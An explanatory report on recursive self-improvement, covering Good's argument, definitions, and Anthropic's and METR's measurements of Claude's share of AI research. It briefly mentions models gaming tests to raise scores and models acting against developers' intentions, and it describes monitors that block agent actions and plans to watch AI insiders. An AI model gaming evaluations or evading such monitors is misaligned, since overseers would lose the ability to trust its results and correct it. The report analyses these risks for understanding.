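# Recursive self-improvement as a path to more capable AI, and how leading developers differ on it

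## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more with the next version. For decades it was a thought experiment. As of the end of 2026, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and several start-ups treat it as a main route to more capable systems. Other developers focus instead on AI that learns how the physical world behaves, or on robots. Microsoft says it wants very capable AI that stays within limits. The companies disagree about what RSI can achieve, whether anyone should let it proceed, and what the term means.

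### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Most of the work happens in that definition. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the remaining steps; as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reads Good, they come to roughly this:

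1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than people do.
3. People designed the machine itself, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it.
5. Therefore, if each machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

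Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", a term that now refers to any rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. Most quotations omit his condition, which Gizmodo included, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. His guess that the machine would rely on vast artificial neural circuitry was a good one, but his date of 2000 was wrong.

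Step 5 has a gap between "better" and "much better". If each machine improved on its maker by half as much as its maker had improved on the one before, the machines would keep getting better but never pass a fixed limit. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) attacks the argument at this step. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but points out that an explosion needs growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. In most fields of research, the easy discoveries come first and each later one takes more effort. Chalmers takes the argument seriously, but his conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters": disasters, disinclination, or active prevention. If a company could hand its research over to AI but chose not to, that would be a defeater, so people would have a choice even if the argument were sound.

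Good also starts from a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual task. What the companies describe today is much closer to a system that writes code faster than any engineer but still needs a person to choose the problem, and Good's reasoning does not cover such a system.

### One term, two senses

Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026) reports that leading AI companies define RSI differently. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others mean AI that pursues the improvement fully autonomously. RSI in the broad sense already exists. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute,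 described the autonomous version, in which AI designs its own next version, then the one after that, and the process speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people.

This report distinguishes two kinds of recursive self-improvement by how much people direct the work. In *AI-assisted improvement*, people set the goals and judge the results while AI does part of the research. In *autonomous self-improvement*, AI plans, builds and tests its successor without meaningful human direction.

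Without a distinction like this, two accurate reports can seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term for AI that helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. The definition also matters for policy. In early December, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to build successors. Such a wait slows AI-assisted improvement, which Anthropic's June definition does not count as recursive self-improvement.

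The "self" in recursive self-improvement is ambiguous, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. In popular culture, the term suggests a program that remakes its own mind overnight. Trishan Panch, a Harvard lecturer whose definition Ta Nea printed, contrasts that picture with what engineers mean, which is that AI takes over research tasks such as writing software, selecting training data and diagnosing errors. In the engineers' sense, a line of products improves, and each product is a separate system from the one that helped make it.

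Some researchers prefer a scale to a division into two categories. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* summarises a September 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The lowest levels leave people largely in charge of development, while at the highest a system finds its own weaknesses, decides how to fix them, and improves its method of improving itself. In the accompanying experiment, a system named A-Evolve-Training tried different training approaches on a mid-sized language model over four cycles, adjusting each round based on the last, and slightly raised the model's test results. Peter Bentley of University College London doubts that this leads to full RSI, since programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades.

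### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, drew the distinction most clearly in November 2026 in Hyperdimensional, where he says he writes for himself and not for the company. He uses *weak recursion* for cases where a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. *Strong recursion* occurs when a technology can autonomously plan and develop its successor, which Ball believes has never happened. Humans don't do it either. Each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, but no one designs their children's brains to be better than their own.

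Ball uses the distinction to argue for laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development, and against a ban on using AI to help build better AI. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at OpenAI and Anthropic and almost none of the strong kind. Published measurements of faster progress concern well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify them.

His employer has an obvious interest in that last conclusion. The definitions don't depend on that interest, but the historical examples may not fit them. People did all the metallurgy and surveyed the railway routes themselves, whereas AI writes some of the research code and proposes some of the experiments. Even in the weak case, then, AI does work that inventors used to do. Weak recursion might therefore become strong gradually, as AI takes over more of these jobs, with no clear border between the two. Ball thinks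 even weak recursion could make capabilities rise faster over the coming year or so than anyone has yet seen, and increase the dangers in biomedicine and chemical design.

### One generation of a model, step by step

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes on long programming jobs. The research team first has to **choose a question**, such as whether the trouble lies in the training data or in how the model keeps track of a long task. AI can already suggest ideas and help to rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and in some cases beat human experts. To run the loop alone, AI would have to pick one idea, drop the rest, and devote scarce computing power to it.

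Then someone **writes the code** for the test and assembles the data, and AI contributes most at this step. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025. A successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used AI to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. These are anecdotes from people who know where the models are strong, and the report also mentions a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. AI makes only small decisions at this step, mostly about how to carry out an existing plan.

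The team now **runs experiments**, usually on small models first because they are cheap. AI can launch the jobs and watch for crashes. Ideas that work go into the **full training run** of the new model, which costs far more. Chan and colleagues note that supervising a run of that size takes rules of thumb and quick interventions, and there is little data on how well AI does it. An autonomous system would have to judge when a run has gone wrong and whether to repair it or start again.

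**Evaluation** is harder to hand over to AI than it looks. AI does best on a *verifiable task*, one whose result a program can check easily and automatically, such as code that must pass tests. Where no such check exists, companies often use one language model to grade another's output, and Toner and colleagues say this now happens at massive scale. But a model can raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the test. Someone has to decide what "better" means and notice when a score rises without any gain in ability.

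Finally, somebody **decides which changes to keep** and whether the new model is fit for use. Companies often give a model to their own researchers before releasing it to the public. This *internal deployment* closes the loop, because the new model can immediately start working on code and ideas for its successor.

In this account, AI could write every line of code and the process would still be AI-assisted improvement, provided people choose the questions and judge the results. But Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, so a manager who approves each decision without being able to follow the reasons for it provides little oversight. A company could slide into autonomous self-improvement that way, with people still nominally in charge at every step.

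### Units of measurement

*Compute* is computing power. Training compute is used to train models, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that progress at Anthropic had sped up and said that more training compute was not the cause. Ball replied that Anthropic's coding, experiment design and data generation run on inference compute, which every leading laboratory has expanded enormously. Part of what looks like AI improving AI could therefore come from using more compute to run it.

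A *compute multiplier* is an algorithmic advance that achieves the same capability with less training compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from each advance found so far. If a company finds two independent advances that each halve the compute needed, and also trains with ten times as much compute, its effective compute rises fortyfold.

*Uplift* is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than without it. At an uplift of three, a team finishes in one week what would otherwise take three. Uplift on a single step can be much larger than uplift on the whole project. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instantaneous coding only doubles the pace.

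A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Early in 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that the leading model at the time had an 80% success rate on tasks that take expert coders an hour and ten minutes. The model itself may need far less time, and its horizon would be longer at a 50% success rate.

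A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Any such index leaves out abilities that its benchmarks don't test, and those benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade.

### Three feedback loops

AI can improve AI through software, through the design of chips, or through the number of chips that factories produce.

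In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training methods or data, so the same hardware yields a more capable model, which then looks for the next improvement. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better processors, and AI running on those processors designs the next ones. Chalmers describes a version of this that the researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985, the "speed explosion", in which human-level AI designs the processors it runs on and each faster generation shortens the wait for the next. In the chip-production loop, AI, perhaps with robots, helps to build more chip factories and power stations, and the extra chips run more AI.

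The software loop could run fastest because it doesn't have to wait for construction. A new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build, whereas a company can copy a better training method to all its machines the same day. Chan and colleagues point out that many copies of an automated researcher could also work in parallel, around the clock, as long as there is compute for them.

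That condition is serious because testing new ideas takes compute, and a thousand automated researchers sharing enough hardware for a hundred will spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Researchers disagree about how much this limits progress. If the limit is severe, the software loop will soon slow to the pace of the two hardware loops, but if AI can learn enough from experiments that use little compute, the software loop could run well ahead of them for a while. How quickly capabilities would then rise depends on how much each improvement helps find the next, which Good's argument doesn't specify.

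### The routes most often set against it

Some developers doubt that models trained mainly on text and code will get far enough, however well those models improve one another. They have two main alternatives. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, such as what happens to a glass if a robot arm pushes it. *Embodied intelligence* is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, usually a robot. Both aim at abilities that are hard to check by running a program. Bentley raises a similar difficulty in criticizing current self-improvement experiments, because he thinks it is far harder to build AI that can test its results in real-world conditions. Developers who pursue either alternative therefore often expect the software loop to stop making progress at some point. But both alternatives are compatible with RSI,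 which is a way of building AI and can be applied to world models and robots too. An AI that writes good training code can write it for a world model as readily as for a chatbot. Capable robots could also help build chip factories, which would speed up the slowest of the three loops.

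## Anthropic: how much of its research Claude does

Anthropic uses Claude to build the next Claude, and since June 2026 it has published figures on how much of the work Claude does. The company calls this both an opportunity and a serious risk. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects AI that can do AI research to be good at the rest of science too, and hopes for large benefits in healthcare. Its main fear is that people will lose control of AI systems. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and if such models build their successors, those faults could become more frequent and harder to understand.

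Anthropic also has a financial interest in these figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's November stock-market listing, Mowshowitz concludes that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The company therefore wants investors to think Claude speeds up its research, but its own safety rules get more demanding if Claude speeds it up too much.

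### Writing the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared production software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits and runs code itself. If anything, 80% is too low, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes files generated by ordinary programs rather than written by people. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a reprinted Barron's column, gives 90% for September.

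This tells us who types the code. It doesn't tell us who decided what to build, or whether it was worth building.

The volume of code is even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Mint reports a third-quarter figure from the prospectus of 45 times the 2024 level. If code volume tracked research progress, Anthropic's research would have sped up more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. But Anthropic's own estimate of the overall acceleration was less than twofold in August, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the company's filings and reports.

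In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to estimate how much AI increased their output. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it shouldn't be counted as research time saved. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge guessed would have taken a person four years.

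Staff don't all agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such session began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting, which would normally have taken two or three days. The success rate relies on another copy of Claude's judgment of which sessions succeeded, a caveat that applies to several of Anthropic's measures.

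Engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change as well, although this means that Claude increasingly checks code it wrote itself. In a test on old code, the company found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

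### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The output still has to pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

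The size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic says not to read much into the absolute number. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy waste from the code that trains Claude, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is sounder because they all started from the same code. It shows that Claude improved enormously in less than a year at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic check. A good part of the engineering work at an AI company is verifiable tasks like this one.

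### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, which is harder. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a wrong turn before the session recovered. Several Claude models then saw the work up to each moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It judged that Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

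The test put the researchers at a disadvantage, because Anthropic chose moments when their next step was already known to have been a detour. Even so, in more than a third of cases the judge did not prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion. To check whether the judge simply favoured Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

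Together, the two results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a share *p* of a researcher's decisions are wrong turns and the rest are sound. If the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, its suggestion would beat the researcher's in this share of all decisions:

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

That reaches one half only when *p* is about 0.68, so Claude would have the better idea more often than not only if researchers went wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic's researchers surely go wrong less often than that. Claude could still give a useful second opinion to someone who suspects they are stuck. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is probably the most important part of the result, because both figures come from the same set of moments and the same kind of judge.

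### Whole projects, with and without a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it describes as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The experiment had a natural scale. At the bottom is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and at the top is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of that gap it recovers:

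(result − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the well-trained strong model gets 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97%. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times the 80 or so that two people work in an ordinary week. They were cheap to run, as their computing power cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

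Anthropic adds two caveats. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". Anthropic doesn't explain in the essay why it didn't, but the set-up suggests a likely reason. The agents could test one idea after another against a numerical score, and a long search of that kind tends to favour whatever suits the particular models and data used. If that happened here, part of the 97% reflects how well the agents fitted their solution to the test rather than a general method, and a researcher would still have to work out which part.

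In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks with no score to work toward. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the work, rejected both results.

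Two papers are a very small sample. Researchers who have spent months on one approach may also judge a different one harshly, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But agents did far better than two researchers when they had a score to raise, and achieved little without one, even though they built everything they needed. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of its own staff's experience, in which Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals.

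Anthropic argues that Claude's weakness at picking good problems may matter less than it appears to. In its view, ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if Claude never learned to pick good problems, people could set the directions, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and leave the rest to Claude.

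Taken literally, that would allow research to speed up at most about elevenfold. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a project can't go any faster, the whole project can speed up at most 1/*f* times, and here *f* is 9%. But Anthropic's estimate of its actual acceleration in August was under twofold. By the same formula, even if Claude did its share of the work instantly, a twofold gain would mean that half of the original time went on things it hadn't sped up. Choosing problems can't account for all of that. Waiting for experiments to run, reviewing code and a shortage of computing power probably account for much of it, and better judgement by Claude would help with only some of these.

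### The R&D Automation Index

The June figures each cover one kind of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced a figure for the whole range, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the August shares used to calculate the table's AL3 figure.

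| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from nothing to lighter assistance | Less than 10% |

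The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February, but the increase to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. The index counts work above a threshold, so if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest gain in ability could have moved them all above it at once. "Leads" also somewhat overstates Claude's role, because someone who leads a project usually helps decide its aim, whereas at AL4 a person still sets the aim and supervises the work. All the work Anthropic measured is therefore AI-assisted improvement, and most of it happens under close human direction.

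The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how people at Anthropic carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels.

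Claude itself rated how much of the work Claude does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the industry's lack of a standard method. The records also omit some human work. Two researchers who settle a project's direction over lunch leave no trace in Slack, while an agent logs nearly everything it does, so even an honest rater working from those records could give people too little credit. People who know the projects could re-rate a sample of the tasks by hand to measure the error.

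Anthropic also published figures on supervision, which may matter more for safety than the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than one billion decisions, so that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions in a month. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see around 50 of those, so human supervision depends largely on the automated systems selecting the right transcripts.

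About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. The company considers this a cautious estimate and says safety research often needs more thought than computing power.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which risks call for which precautions, sets a threshold for when automated research becomes dangerous. Zinner describes two ways Anthropic can reach it. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Nobody claims that Claude is close to this.

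The other concerns speed. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, meaning that a single year brings the gains that would otherwise have taken two. Several conditions apply:

- The pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
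- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

This is a stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity. If everyone at Anthropic worked twice as fast but had no extra computing power for experiments, the company's models would probably improve less than twice as fast. The test is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe how quickly the models would have improved without Claude's help.

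Anthropic became less confident over the year that it was below the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's own evidence inadequate to establish this. In August, Anthropic again judged that the doubling hadn't happened, but it was less sure because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Once a model does nearly everything on a test, a better model can't score much higher, so Anthropic had to rely on less direct evidence.

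On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes its safety tests of those models, still rated the risk as low. Anthropic judged that the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's contribution to the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

Anthropic then had to describe the risk to investors in its prospectus, which it filed on 26 October and amended twice. Zinner compares the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed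 from current models.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, the filing covers the direction of the company's research, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expectation. That allowance makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the benchmarks would take its precautions too late.

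Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation as they could a measurement, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR had access to confidential data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found in the autumn that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of improvement. But Anthropic redacted most of the report's main evidence, saying that the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public can see the conclusion and very little of the argument for it.

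### What follows from meeting it

The threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned with their developers' intentions, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Zinner notes that Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own.

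These plans address a concern that Anthropic described to investors. As Claude takes over more of the work, the organisation may lose sight of some processes, and people may find them difficult to understand and control. Recording everything helps only if someone can interpret the records, and Anthropic already relies on AI for most of that interpretation.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also said in its 2 November filing that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and create new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it is considering changing the policy to preserve human control. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had put part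 of the existing policy into effect. The company has also promised to publish more on its overall acceleration and on what meeting the threshold implies.

The most concrete change so far is the two-week wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei, who has called for the whole industry to slow down, announced it on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, which carries a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if its safety and security work fell short.

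## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's measurements of its own progress are open to doubt because the company made them itself. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

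METR had reason to doubt that it would find this acceleration. Research tends to get harder over time, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something other than compute. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in the doubling after seeing the internal evidence, although the team still disagreed about it.

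### What METR could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, staff numbers, records of who had contributed to which advances, and spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR believes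 these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration, so their help was valuable, but it made the assessment less independent than an audit in which outsiders gather all the evidence themselves.

The unreleased models mattered most because anyone working only from public releases would have missed the most recent months of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

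In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the roughly 100 pages that METR submitted. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

### Comparing two slopes

The public part of the estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Plotting the models' scores against time shows how many points a year Anthropic has been gaining. METR compared the rate since October 2025 with the rate before it:

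acceleration = points per year after October 2025 ÷ points per year before

METR found an acceleration of 1.9, meaning that the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, as it would if it went from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 19. This doesn't mean the models are twice as capable. The comparison also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

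| What METR estimated | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth of the AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The confidence interval covers the statistical noise within one analysis, while the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the analysis. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says METR tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models. Almost every version still gave a result of around two, so 1.1 seems to be an unusual result rather than an equally likely one.

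METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for this ratio, may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate would have been 36% higher, the same recent progress would be only a 1.4-fold acceleration.

That happens to match the result for all developers, and METR has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, and part of its later rise may have been catching up with rivals. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make those companies a poor comparison. The first explanation would weaken the case for a lasting acceleration, because catching up is a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the issue with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

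The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted across a jump is steeper than the trend on either side of it. Once Ord allows for the jump, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

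If Mythos was just a jump, its successors should have gone back to improving at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone fit that account but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models. Still, three models over a few months can't separate a jump from a steeper trend very precisely, and both may have happened. Even in Ord's version, Anthropic is moving 40% faster than before.

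### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute each year during the earlier period, so the old slope includes the effect of that growth. Training compute would have had to grow faster than before to explain a steeper slope.

This doesn't fully answer Ord's objection. Compute can grow steadily over several years and still arrive in large steps, because a company doesn't train its biggest model every month. One large step soon after October 2025 could make the later line steeper without a lasting change in how fast compute grows.

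METR also considered other causes. Rodriguez reports that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, one of the models that make the later slope so steep, supports this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying, after interviewing the people who made the advances, that it can attribute the identifiable gains to "human research, not AI assistance".

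METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks AI's contribution grew over the year, so the guess is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. There is little public evidence for the guess. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, but other things changed at the same time. Several researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their area a lot. One said the team had found very promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR heard that AI helps mostly as an assistant, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

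If 80% means a share of the extra speed, and Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI by itself multiplies the pace by about 1.7. AI supplies 0.8 of the one-unit increase, so without it Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. With METR's wider range for the overall pace, the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.1, even if the 80% is exactly right. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and most of the reasoning behind it is missing from the public version.

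### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

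Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, could do four hours of work in one, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain would be three times as large.

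METR's own experiments are the main reason to distrust people's impressions of their speed. In its first study, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI was making them faster.

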